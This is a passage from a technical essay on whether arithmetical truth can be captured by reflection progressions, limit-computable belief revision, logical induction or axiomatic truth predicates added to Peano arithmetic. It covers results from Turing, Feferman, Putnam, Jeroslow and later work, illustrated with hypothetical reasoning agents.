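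The argument does not use the consistency axioms from the finite stages. Torkel Franzén points out in a mailing-list message, *Re: Progressions of theories*, that Turing goes to stage ω only because it is the first stage after the start where he can introduce an odd description of the axioms. A could do the same with PA itself by describing a theory in which "x is an axiom if x is an axiom of PA, or if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample and x is 0 = 1". If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency of the theory under this description implies the conjecture, so a single consistency statement is enough to prove it.

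The trick also works for consistency statements from much later in the sequence, since these are Π₁ sentences too. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) therefore calls Turing's theorem a mixed blessing. With the right notation, stage ω + 1 proves the consistency of a theory far beyond it, so a stage's number is a poor measure of its strength.

Turing had hoped to grade theorems by "depth", with deeper ones needing larger ordinals. This makes sense only if what a stage proves depends on its ordinal and not on the notation. He showed that under almost any reasonable system of notations, no complete sequence has this property. Suppose that some sentence B is provable at every notation for ω² + 1 but at no notation for a smaller ordinal. Given any Π₁ sentence P, one can write a program that outputs notations for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on while it searches for a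 counterexample to P. If it finds one, it then goes up by one at each step. The limit of these ordinals is ω² if P is true and smaller if P is false, so B is provable one stage after the limit exactly when P is true. A program could then list all the true Π₁ sentences by searching for proofs of B, which is impossible.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing expected his sequences, which used a form of local reflection, to prove every true Π₂ sentence as well, but he couldn't show it. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short argument that local reflection never proves more than PA together with all the true Π₁ sentences. The argument assumes that this limit holds for T(a) and shows that it still holds after adding an axiom "if T(a) proves P, then P". If T(a) proves P, then PA and the true Π₁ sentences already prove P, and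 the axiom follows from P. If T(a) does not prove P, that fact is a true Π₁ sentence, and the axiom follows from it.

Goodstein's theorem is a true Π₂ sentence that does not follow from PA and the true Π₁ sentences. So A could iterate local reflection along every ordinal notation and never prove it, though A could prove it with a single use of uniform reflection.

Feferman then proved that if A iterates uniform reflection, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some notation. His proof was notoriously difficult. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler proof in three parts.

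For each arithmetical sentence P, one can construct an ordering that a program can decide and that is well-ordered, meaning it has no endless path backwards, exactly when P is true. For example, P might say that there is an x such that R(x, y) holds for every y, where R is checkable. The ordering then consists of all finite sequences whose entries are counterexamples y for x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on. If P is true because x = 5 works, no sequence has more than five entries. If P is false, every x has a counterexample, so some sequence can continue forever. The ordering places each sequence after its own extensions and compares any other two by the first entry where they differ. A sequence that continues forever therefore gives an endless path backwards, and any endless path backwards leads to such a sequence.

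Transfinite induction along an ordering is the principle that if a property holds for an item whenever it holds for all earlier items, then it holds for every item. If we add this principle to PA for the ordering just described and all arithmetical properties, the resulting theory proves P.

Suppose that the theory at one place in the ordering proves induction up to each earlier place. Uniform reflection for that theory then gives induction up to all the earlier places at once, which local reflection could not do, and so up to the place itself. Löb's theorem lets PA prove the claim that this works all the way along the ordering without using transfinite induction, which would be circular. PA can prove that if the claim is provable in PA, then it is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the claim. With one more place added at the end of the ordering, uniform reflection proves induction along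 the whole original ordering and therefore proves P.

Feferman's construction needed only ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues lower this bound to ω^ω and show that nothing smaller is enough for all arithmetical truths. They also work out how far A has to extend its axioms for sentences at each level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The answer depends on whether A uses Kleene's notations or any ordering that a program can decide and that PA proves to be linear.

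| True sentences | Length that suffices with any such ordering | Length that suffices with Kleene's notations |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π₃ | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π₅ | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| All arithmetical truths | below ω^ω | below ω^ω |

From the Π₃ row on, the lengths in the middle column are the best possible. Those in the right column are suspected to be as well, but this has not been proved. For Π₁ sentences the middle column is finite because the description of even a tiny ordering can encode a sentence. For example, a program can describe an ordering that has one item if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but gains infinitely many more, ordered densely like the fractions, if there is a counterexample. Kleene's system gives each finite ordinal only one notation, so no sentence can be encoded this way before stage ω.

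Every arithmetical truth is provable before stage ω^ω. Pakhomov and colleagues regard the existence of any such bound as a negative result, because it means that the number of steps needed to prove a sentence doesn't measure the sentence's strength. Logicians do get a useful measure when they restrict themselves to natural notations, with nothing hidden in them.

### Whether truth is provability at some notation

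Let U(a) be the theory A reaches by iterating uniform reflection along an ordinal notation a. By Feferman's theorem, every arithmetical truth is provable in U(a) for some a, and nothing false is, because all these theories are sound. So "P is true" could mean "U(a) proves P for some notation a". The moving-target objection does not apply to this definition, because its meaning doesn't change as A adds axioms.

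But A can't state this definition in arithmetic. "U(a) proves P" is an arithmetical formula, so if "a is a notation" were one too, the whole definition would be arithmetical, and Tarski's theorem rules out an arithmetical definition of arithmetical truth. To define notations, A needs a language that can quantify over sets of numbers. In such a language, A can already define arithmetical truth more simply, using the set X.

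A must also require a to be a notation. Otherwise every sentence would count as true, because U(a) is inconsistent for some numbers a.

The definition doesn't give A a way to find out what is true, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a notation at which P is provable is at least as hard as recognising that P is true. In the proof by Pakhomov and colleagues, for example, the ordering for P is well-ordered only if P is true, so A would have to know which sentences are true to know which of these orderings to use.

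No program can produce a single list of notations that works for every sentence, so A cannot use one to avoid choosing a notation for each sentence. The reason is the same as for why no computable schedule of sound extensions proves every truth. No arithmetical formula defines a sufficient set of notations either, since it would give an arithmetical definition of truth. Turing had noticed, similarly, that his own sequences can be complete only because no program can tell which numbers are notations. If a program could, a single theory would cover all the stages, and Gödel's theorem would make that theory incomplete.

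Feferman also considered paths, which pass through exactly one notation for each ordinal that has any, with each notation building on the earlier ones. He showed that iterating uniform reflection along some of these paths proves every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that no such path can be defined by a formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", where the condition on the set is arithmetical. Arithmetical truth can be defined this way, so such a path is harder to define than arithmetical truth itself.

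Other paths go just as far but leave some truths unproved. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved this in 1962, and according to another message in the thread on progressions, their result doesn't depend on how one describes the axioms at each stage. Some paths leave even true Π₁ sentences unproved. So an agent could continue through every ordinal that has a notation, never adding a false axiom, and still never prove some truth that a better choice of notations would have let it prove at stage ω + 1.

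Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which is making judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which is arranging the steps so that less intuition is needed. Gödel had shown that no formal system removes the need for intuition. Turing hoped to confine it to judging whether a given number is a notation for an ordinal, and to leave everything else to mechanical steps. Feferman's theorem shows that these judgements would be enough for all of arithmetic. But for most sentences, there is no reason to expect that judging the notation would be easier than judging the sentence itself.

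### Autonomous progressions

A could instead refuse to use a notation for an ordinal until it has proved, at a stage it has already reached, that the ordering leading up to that ordinal is well-ordered. Feferman called sequences with this restriction autonomous. The language of arithmetic can't quite express "well-ordered", because this is a claim about all sets of numbers. So A adds a letter X for an unspecified set and proves transfinite induction for X. Since A has assumed nothing about X, the proof works for every set.

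This restriction rules out the trick used to prove the completeness theorems. Before A can use the ordering that Pakhomov and colleagues associate with a sentence P, it must prove transfinite induction along that ordering. But PA with that induction principle already proves P, so A can use the ordering to prove P only if it can already prove P without it.

A may still go to any stage below ε₀, the limit of the series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, because PA proves transfinite induction for every ordinal below ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA cannot prove it for ε₀ itself.

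A single use of uniform reflection lets A prove induction up to ε₀ and beyond. PA proves that, for every n, PA proves induction up to the nth ordinal in the series. Uniform reflection therefore gives induction up to all of these ordinals, and hence up to ε₀.

The ordinals ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on are those that satisfy ω^α = α. With standard notations, the theory at stage α proves induction for every ordinal below ε_α. The stages below ε₀ therefore allow A to go to any stage below ε_{ε₀}, and those stages allow it to go further still. The process ends at the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α. Every stage below this ordinal proves induction only for ordinals below it, so A never gets permission to reach it.

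Agents can go further if their language also lets them define sets of numbers in levels, where a definition at each level may refer only to sets from lower levels. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently showed in the mid-1960s that autonomous progressions of this kind stop at a much larger ordinal, now called Γ₀. Some logicians think this is the limit of what one can justify without assuming a completed totality of all sets of numbers, although others dispute that. These agents still cannot prove some arithmetical truths, such as Harvey Friedman's finite version of Kruskal's theorem, a statement about sequences of finite trees that is provable in set theory.

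No autonomous progression could make provability coincide with truth, whatever ordinal it reaches. A program can carry out the whole process. It lists the theorems of PA, and whenever it finds a proof that an ordering is well-ordered, it also lists the theorems of the stages that proof permits. Everything A could prove in this way therefore belongs to a single theory. That theory is sound, so it does not prove its own consistency. Someone reasoning in set theory can see that every stage A reaches is sound and conclude that the whole process is consistent. A could accept this too, but only by going beyond the autonomous rule.

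If an agent that extends its axioms by reflection may use any correct notation, every arithmetical truth is provable at some stage, but the agent can't tell which notations are correct. If it uses only notations it has proved correct, it can trust each step, but the resulting theory is incomplete.

### The continuum hypothesis

Some mathematical questions remain open even if A gets every notation right. The continuum hypothesis states that any infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. It isn't an arithmetical sentence, so no theory in the language of PA can express it. ZFC can express it, but if ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in the late 1930s, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Turing's thesis has a short digression on computable analogues of the hypothesis, but he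 wrote that such results have no real relevance to the original.

If A starts from ZFC instead of PA and iterates uniform reflection for every sentence about sets, it still doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis at any notation, provided that ZFC has a model whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones. From such a model, Gödel's and Cohen's methods produce two others, one in which the hypothesis is true and one in which it is false. Both keep the ordinary natural numbers, so "ZFC proves P" holds in them only when P has an actual proof. P is then true in both, because both are models of ZFC. So every reflection axiom for ZFC holds in both, and the same argument applies to every later stage.

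To adopt the continuum hypothesis or its negation, A therefore needs a reason other than trust in what it already accepts. The most familiar new axioms about very large sets don't settle the question either, as Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967.

A disagreement about the continuum hypothesis also differs from the one between B and C, who made different predictions about whether a program searching for a contradiction in PA would halt. If one agent adds the hypothesis to ZFC and another adds its negation, both prove exactly the same arithmetical sentences. So both can derive the same predictions about programs, and even knowing every arithmetical truth would not tell them which of them is right.

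## Truth as what changing agents accept in the limit

Up to now A has only added axioms. Reasoners also withdraw them, as Frege had to after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his system in 1902. An agent that can withdraw axioms may adopt one because it is useful and nobody has refuted it, a weaker reason than trust in what the agent already accepts. What the agent accepts today is then a poor guide to truth, but perhaps a true sentence is one that the agent always accepts from some point on. In 1878, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed something similar for truth in general, identifying it with the opinion that all investigators are fated to reach in the end.

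This definition has several advantages. It refers to A's whole history, so its meaning stays the same when A changes its axioms. It allows for mistakes, as long as A eventually corrects them. A can use it to say that one of its present axioms might be false, meaning that A might one day drop it for good. And if a program carries out the revisions, A can write the definition in the language of arithmetic.

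### Trial-and-error predicates

In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what a machine could decide if it could revise its answers. The machine receives a number and prints a finite series of yeses and noes, the last of which must be correct. An observer has no way to tell whether the latest answer is the last. A trial-and-error predicate is one that some machine can decide this way. Logicians now also call such predicates limit-computable.

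A machine can decide provability in PA in the limit. It prints "no", searches for a proof, and prints "yes" if it finds one. To decide whether a Π₁ sentence is true, it prints "yes", searches for a counterexample, and prints "no" if it finds one. If PA is sound, as this section assumes, the machine prints "yes" for Con(PA) and never changes its answer. Its final answer is correct for every Π₁ sentence, including Goldbach's conjecture, whereas every sound theory leaves some true Π₁ sentence unproved.

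An extra quantifier makes this possible. "T proves P" means that there is a proof, which a finite check can verify. "The machine accepts P from some stage on" means that there is a stage such that, at every later stage, the answer is "yes", which is a Σ₂ statement. If the machine always settles, this is equivalent to the Π₂ statement that for every stage there is a later one at which the answer is "yes". So every trial-and-error predicate is both Σ₂ and Π₂, or Δ₂.

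Putnam also proved the converse. Suppose P(x) holds exactly when some a passes a checkable test R(x, a, b) for every b, and fails exactly when some a passes another checkable test S(x, a, b) for every b. A machine can put the candidates for both tests in one list and choose the first one for which it has found no counterexample b. It answers "yes" if this is a candidate for R and "no" if it is a candidate for S. Only the test for the correct answer has a candidate without counterexamples, so the machine eventually reaches one and stays with it.

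No machine of this kind is eventually right about every Π₂ sentence, because truth for Π₂ sentences is not a Σ₂ predicate. Goodstein's theorem is a Π₂ sentence, but a machine can easily be right about that one sentence by always outputting "yes" for it.

### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, applied the idea to whole systems of reasoning. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, gives the definition. An experimental logic is a relation H(t, x, y), which a program can check, meaning that at time t the reasoner accepts y as a justification of the sentence x. Two notions of acceptance follow:

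- A sentence is *recurring* if the reasoner accepts some justification of it at arbitrarily late times.
- It is *stable* if there is one justification that the reasoner accepts from some time on.

The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable. Requiring a single lasting justification matters for a sentence such as "there is an x such that F(x) never fails". If the sentence is false, the reasoner can still accept it forever by proposing x = 0, then x = 1 when that fails, and so on, so the sentence recurs even though no justification of it lasts.

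Hájek (1977), in *Experimental Logics and Π⁰₃ Theories*, dropped the justifications and kept only the times at which the reasoner accepts each sentence. He described experimental logics as models of reasoning in which people delete some axioms and accept new ones, assuming that these changes have a mechanical cause. The sets of theorems of convergent logics are exactly the Δ₂ sets, so Jeroslow's convergent reasoners and Putnam's machines arrive at the same sets.

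Godziszewski argues that this reach is also the limit of what people can know in mathematics. Everyone accepts searching for a proof, a method that may change its answer once, from "no" to "yes". He thinks it would be arbitrary to reject a method that may change once from "yes" to "no", and so one should accept any method that eventually settles on an answer. But unlike someone who finds a proof, someone who has accepted Con(PA) for a century because no contradiction has turned up still doesn't know that the answer is final.

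### An agent that keeps what it has not refuted

Suppose A lists all arithmetical sentences as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. On day n, it starts with PA as its axioms and goes through the first n sentences in order. It adds each one to its axioms unless one of the first n possible proofs derives a contradiction from the enlarged set.

A can change its mind about P₁ only once, from keeping it to dropping it. It may change its mind about P₂ up to three times. For example, it might drop P₂ for contradicting P₁, take it back after dropping P₁, and then drop it again on finding that it contradicts PA. In general, A changes its mind about the nth sentence at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so it eventually stops changing its mind about each sentence. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) studies related procedures, called dialectical systems, in which a mathematician chooses axioms by trial and error. When these systems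 produce a complete theory, the number of changes also has a computable bound.

The sentences A keeps in the limit form a consistent theory, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of them and A would find it. The theory is also complete: it contains either P or ¬P for every sentence P. If A drops P for good, then PA and the earlier sentences it has kept prove ¬P.

A complete theory fixes most of what was wrong with using "provable" for "true".

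| Property | Provable in PA | Accepted by A in the limit | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| If "P or Q" has it, P or Q has it | no | yes | yes |
| Exactly one of P and ¬P has it | no | yes | yes |
| If "there is an x such that F(x)" has it, some F(n) has it | no | no | yes |

However, the result depends on the order of the list. If Con(PA) comes first, A never drops it, because PA + Con(PA) is consistent. A's limit then contains everything that B accepts. If ¬Con(PA) comes first, A never drops that either, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent. A therefore rejects Con(PA), and its limit contains everything that C accepts. Two agents with these two lists would disagree about Con(PA) forever, even if they followed the same procedure and shared every proof they found.

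If a sentence counted as true only when A would accept it in the limit whatever the order of the list, then every consistent extension of PA would have to prove it, so only the theorems of PA would count as true.

### Why every such limit contains a falsehood

No ordering makes A's limit correct. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that the language of arithmetic can define complete theories like A's limit. "A accepts x from some stage on" is an arithmetical formula, and by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines a theory that is both sound and complete. A's limit is complete, so it contains a false sentence. The same holds for every limit-computable complete theory that extends PA, however the agent chooses its axioms.

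The diagonal lemma helps locate the falsehood more precisely. It gives a sentence M that PA proves equivalent to "for every stage there is a later stage at which A does not accept M". From some stage on, A either always accepts M or never does.

1. Suppose A accepts M at every stage after n. M implies that A fails to accept M at some stage after n, so A's limit contains this prediction, which is false.
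2. Suppose instead that A rejects M at every stage after n. Its limit then contains ¬M, which implies that A accepts M from some stage on. So the limit contains the false prediction that A accepts M at some stage after n.

Either way, A accepts in the limit that another change of mind about M will follow the one that is in fact the last. This false prediction is a Σ₁ sentence, of the same form as "this program halts". A is therefore wrong at the lowest level at which a sound theory can leave a sentence undecided. C makes the same kind of error by expecting a search to succeed when it never will.

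Jeroslow proved a more general theorem that doesn't require completeness. If a convergent experimental logic is consistent, contains PA and is closed under logical deduction, it lacks some true Π₁ sentence. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, point out that no complete theory of this kind therefore contains all the true Π₁ sentences. They also cite the theorem that the set of all true sentences is the only ω-consistent complete extension of PA. So A's limit must contain a sentence saying that some number has a property, along with sentences denying that 0, 1, 2 or any other number has it.

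By the completeness theorem, A's limit has a model, and because the limit is complete, its sentences are exactly the ones true in that model. In this sense "accepted in the limit" means "true", but the model contains infinite numbers, and A's further change of mind about M happens at an infinite stage in it.

This is consistent with the machine that is eventually right about every Π₁ sentence, because that machine judges each sentence separately and doesn't draw conclusions from its judgements. If A took all the true Π₁ sentences as axioms, in addition to PA, and tried to work out what follows, it might forever keep finding proofs of P from Π₁ sentences that later turn out false, and never settle on P. Godziszewski shows that the difficulty remains if A adds only the Π₁ sentences that PA leaves undecided, all of which are true because PA refutes the false ones. His conclusion that undecidable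 sentences are not learnable is a little misleading. By searching for proofs and refutations, a machine can learn which Π₁ sentences PA leaves undecided, but no machine can learn the whole theory that follows from them.

An agent could still insist on deciding every Π₁ sentence correctly. Salehi and Seraji show how to construct a complete theory that includes all the true ones, but its definition is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. An agent could reach this theory only as a limit of limits, through a series of procedures that each settle on an answer, with those answers settling in turn. Hájek had already generalised Jeroslow's theorem to show that such a theory omits some true Π₂ sentence. Each further limit raises the lowest level at which errors occur by one, but no finite number of limits removes them all.

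### Beliefs that no test refutes

Like C, an agent that has kept ¬Con(PA) will never observe anything that refutes it. Pavlovic and Pavlovic study beliefs that are testable but unfalsifiable, and expect bots and other automated learners to converge on them.

Their agents have belief states that consist of a theory and a model that interprets it, and an agent can change either one. Besides adding axioms, it can change the model so that a false statement becomes true. One of their examples is a dealer who makes a false claim to close a deal, confident of finding further claims that will make it true.

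The agents write their beliefs in a language that, like a programming language, can describe every process under consideration. A process takes an input, gives an output and moves to a new state. For each process, a fixed-point construction related to the diagonal lemma assigns a belief to every state. Interpreting that belief gives the same outputs as the process gives in that state, and updating it gives the belief assigned to the next state. So whatever the process does, the agent's current belief already includes the update that will explain it. Pavlovic and Pavlovic call this belief completeness, and stress that updated theories are complete because of the same self-reference that makes fixed theories incomplete.

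This seems a good description of how an agent can be safe from refutation, and it counts against defining truth as whatever survives revision. Pavlovic and Pavlovic themselves note that a theory with a model may be "consistent but wrong". The forecast about automated learners needs more support, because a proof that such beliefs exist for every process doesn't show that a learner would reach them. A is also more restricted than their agents as long as its subject remains the ordinary numbers. It can revise its beliefs about them, but it can't make ¬Con(PA) true by changing what "number" means.

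### Degrees of belief

A could also assign a sentence a probability instead of choosing whether to keep or drop it. Demski had this in mind in 2009 when he suggested that a system could learn successively higher languages in Tarski's hierarchy. If the system gives its axioms probability 1, everything that follows from them also has probability 1, and it can learn nothing from proving a theorem. So he proposed starting the axioms below 1. Theorems would then still seem to the system to need explaining, and it would invent concepts to explain them. A truth predicate for arithmetic would be a natural one, since it explains why searches for a contradiction in PA keep failing.

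Five days later, Demski raised a difficulty he credited to Yudkowsky. A system that uses a computable method to assign probabilities to questions about halting will sometimes be almost certain that a program never halts, and be wrong. Suppose there were a level of confidence at which the system was never wrong, and it eventually reached that level for every program that runs forever. One could then decide whether any program halts by running it until either it halted or the system became that confident. Demski drew the worrying conclusion that one shouldn't trust such reasoning, but he was reluctant to give it up, since it seems reasonable to think that ZFC is probably consistent because people have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction.

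*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied the kind of updating rule that Demski's sketch lacked. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as an answer to how an agent should treat statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. A trader is a strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time (roughly, quickly enough to be practical), and it exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is any series of prices that no trader can exploit.

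The algorithm that produces such prices has three parts:

1. A budgeter scales down each trader's purchases so that it can't lose more than a fixed sum.
2. A trading firm combines all the possible traders into one, giving later ones on the list less weight.
3. A market maker looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Traders have to respond continuously to prices, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such prices exist.

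Many properties follow from the absence of exploitable prices. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor learns patterns long before it could prove the individual cases. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 10% to a given late digit being 7.

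The inductor also comes to trust the theory whose theorems it sees. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols" approaches 1. The same holds for stronger consistent theories, including ZFC if it is consistent, even when the inductor sees only the theorems of PA. This partly vindicates Demski's argument from long use.

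But the price of Con(PA) itself never approaches 1. If PA doesn't refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy more and more shares as they became cheaper, spend at most a dollar in total, and hold shares with an unlimited possible payoff. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that if PA doesn't prove a sentence, its limiting price is below 1. So every sentence that PA leaves undecided, including Con(PA), has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If A defined "true" as "has probability 1 in the limit", the true sentences would be exactly the theorems of PA. A lower threshold such as 50% wouldn't work either, because two sentences can each pass it when their conjunction does not.

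Mercier and colleagues show why a better method of assigning probabilities couldn't avoid this. Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "there is an x such that F(x)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" as n grows. Together with the ordinary laws of probability and certainty about PA's theorems, this condition forces every true arithmetical sentence to have probability 1 and every false one 0. For example, Con(PA) must have probability 1 because PA proves every instance of it. The general proof goes level by level through the arithmetical hierarchy, starting with the Σ₁ sentences. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines such probabilities, so no program approaches them even in the limit. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are limit-computable, so they must violate Gaifman's condition.

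A logical inductor assigns probabilities to the sentences of one language. To move to the next language, A would have to add a new predicate and choose axioms for it. A logical inductor therefore doesn't carry out Demski's plan of moving up through Tarski's languages.

Mercier and colleagues also doubt that probabilities are much use if a program can only approach them in the limit. If approximations always rise towards their target, a reasoner at least knows that the probability is no lower than the current figure. With a limit-computable probability, the current figure may be too high or too low by any amount. Statisticians also rely on results about what happens in the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds, and call it impractical.

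## Adding "true" as a new primitive predicate

A can use a word without defining it. PA has no definitions of "plus" and "times", only axioms about how they behave. A could treat truth in the same way, by adding a new predicate True(x) to its language along with some axioms. Tarski's theorem allows this, because it only rules out defining truth in the language of arithmetic. If True applies only to sentences of the old language, the liar sentence doesn't lead to a contradiction, because it contains True and so isn't in the old language.

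A still has to choose the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) surveys many options, of which three matter most here:

- **The equivalences** are the sentences True('P') ↔ P, one for each arithmetical sentence P.
- **The clauses** are the four conditions that defined the set X (for equations, "not", "and" and "every"), now restated as axioms about True. A keeps PA's induction axioms, but only for formulas that do not contain True.
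- **The clauses with induction** also include an induction axiom for every formula that contains True.

### What the equivalences add

With the equivalences, A can write "every sentence in the archive is true" and use it. If the archive contains P, A infers True('P') and then P. A can also state its policy on new axioms in one sentence, which requires every arithmetical consequence of an axiom to be true. Without the new predicate, A needed a different formula for each level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

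But the equivalences are conservative over PA, meaning they prove no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. Suppose A derives an arithmetical sentence from PA and the equivalences. The derivation uses only finitely many of them, say those for P₁, P₂ and P₃. A can replace True(x) throughout the derivation with the arithmetical formula "x = 'P₁' and P₁, or x = 'P₂' and P₂, or x = 'P₃' and P₃". The three equivalences become theorems of PA, and the conclusion stays the same because it doesn't contain True. Induction axioms that contain True become ordinary induction axioms, so the equivalences are still conservative if those axioms are added.

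Like Weaver, Tarski thought the equivalences were too weak because general laws don't follow from them. For example, we can use them to prove for any particular sentence P that either P or ¬P is true, but not to prove the general law that this holds for every sentence.

### Proving that PA is consistent

The clauses are general statements about all arithmetical sentences, so they do give such laws. With induction, they also prove Con(PA), by the argument that Weaver used for a defined notion of truth. In detail, it goes as follows:

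1. Every axiom of PA is true. The few basic axioms follow from the clauses directly. For the induction axioms, let F be any arithmetical formula, and suppose that "F(0)" and "for every x, if F(x) then F(x + 1)" are both true. By the clauses, F(n + 1) is true whenever F(n) is. Induction on the formula "F(n) is true" shows that F(n) is true for every n, so "for every x, F(x)" is true.
2. The rules preserve truth. For example, if P and "if P then Q" are true, the clauses imply that Q is true.
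3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof from PA is true.
4. So every theorem of PA is true: for every x, if Prov_PA(x), then True(x). Logicians call this statement global reflection.
5. "0 = 1" is not true, because 0 and 1 have different values. PA therefore doesn't prove it, which is what Con(PA) states.

Steps 1 and 3 apply induction to a formula that contains True. Con(PA) is an arithmetical sentence that PA cannot prove, so the clauses with induction are not conservative.

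Global reflection also gives uniform reflection for PA. If PA proves F(n) for every n, each F(n) is true, so A can conclude that F holds of every number. The clauses with induction therefore prove Goodstein's theorem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they prove the same arithmetical sentences as the theory ACA, which adds to PA the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas define. A can translate statements about sets into statements about truth by using formulas in place of sets and replacing "n belongs to the set" with "the formula is true of n".

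| Sentence | Equivalences | Clauses | Clauses with induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" is true if and only if P and Q are, for all P and Q | no | yes | yes |
| Every theorem of PA is true | no | no | yes |
| Con(PA) | no | no | yes |
| Goodstein's theorem | no | no | yes |

These results bear on the disagreement between B and C. C accepts ¬Con(PA), so it contradicts itself if it adopts the clauses with induction. It can adopt the clauses alone without contradiction, but it still believes that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA and that the last line of this proof is false. If it also grants that all the axioms in the proof are true and that each step preserves truth, it has to say that the proof contains false lines but no first one, which induction for "true" would rule out.

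C could object that this only moves the disagreement to a stronger theory, since another agent could adopt PA plus the clauses with induction and add as an axiom that this theory is inconsistent. A can apply the new predicate to every arithmetical sentence but still can't prove every arithmetical truth.

### Why the clauses alone add no arithmetic

Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan showed in 1981 that the clauses without induction for True are conservative over PA. Ali Enayat and Albert Visser published a simpler proof in 2015, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose PA does not prove P. By the completeness theorem, PA has a model M in which P is false. It is enough to find a larger model in which the same arithmetical sentences are true as in M, with a truth predicate that satisfies the clauses.

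If M contains infinite numbers, some of them code "formulas" of infinite length, and the clauses apply to these as well. Ordinary truth gives no verdict on them, so the proof has to supply verdicts:

1. Take any finite selection of M's formulas. Give the equations among them their correct verdicts. Give arbitrary verdicts to the other formulas whose parts are not in the selection. Then work upwards, using the clauses to settle the rest.
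2. A set of first-order sentences has a model whenever each finite part of it does. So some larger model M₁, which agrees with M about arithmetic, has verdicts that obey the clauses for all of M's formulas at once.
3. M₁ contains new numbers, some of which code new formulas. Extend the verdicts to these in a still larger model M₂, keeping the earlier verdicts, and continue in the same way.
4. The union of all these models has a verdict on every formula in it, and the verdicts obey the clauses. P is still false there, so PA with the clauses does not prove P.

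Because the verdicts in step 1 are arbitrary, the sentence "0 = 1, or (0 = 1, or (0 = 1, or …))", with infinitely many parts, is true in some of these models. The clause for "or" requires one half of it to be true. The first half is false, so the second half, which is the same sentence with one part fewer, must be true. The same reasoning applies to each shorter sentence in turn, without ever reaching a last one. A could exclude such cases by proving, by induction on n, that the disjunction with n parts is not true, but this requires induction on a formula that contains True.

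So adding the word "true" to A, even with general laws about "and", "not" and "every", does not let A prove any new theorems of arithmetic. The new theorems come from applying induction to formulas that contain the word. Tarski made a related claim that the metalanguage must be "essentially richer" than the object language. Heck argues in *The Strength of Truth-Theories* that this can only concern what the metalanguage can express, because even a very weak theory can have a satisfactory truth theory for the language of set theory.

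The clauses don't save A much work either, since a program can convert any proof of an arithmetical sentence from them into a proof from PA in polynomial time. Adding the axiom "every induction axiom of PA is true" is also conservative, so A still proves no new arithmetical sentences, but some proofs become shorter by more than any exponential function. Earlier, A could not tell from shorter proofs whether a new axiom was true or false. If PA is sound, this axiom gives A very short proofs without the risk of proving false arithmetical sentences.

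Fischer and Horsten (2015), in *The Expressive Power of Truth*, recommend truth theories of roughly this kind. They want a theory that excludes no model of PA but that PA cannot simulate by translating "true" into its own terms. Such a theory would let A express more without committing A to anything new about numbers. The clauses by themselves fail both conditions. Lachlan showed that some models of PA have no truth predicate that obeys them, and PA can simulate the clauses if the translation also reinterprets "number".

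### How little it takes to get new arithmetic

In *Truth, Conservativeness, and Provability*, Cieśliński shows that adding "every logical truth is true" to the clauses yields global reflection for PA, and so Con(PA), although this seems as harmless as adding "every induction axiom is true".

The difficulty is to show, without using induction on True, that the induction axioms in a given proof are all true. Suppose they are not. Since logic is true, A can infer that some formula F in those axioms fails at some number a, although F(0) is true and F(n) implies F(n+1) for every n. But F(a) follows from those two assumptions by logic alone, through a long derivation that goes from F(0) to F(1), then to F(2), and so on up to F(a). This derivation replaces the earlier induction on True. Every logical truth is true, so F(a) is true, which is a contradiction. The induction axioms are therefore true,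 and so are their logical consequences.

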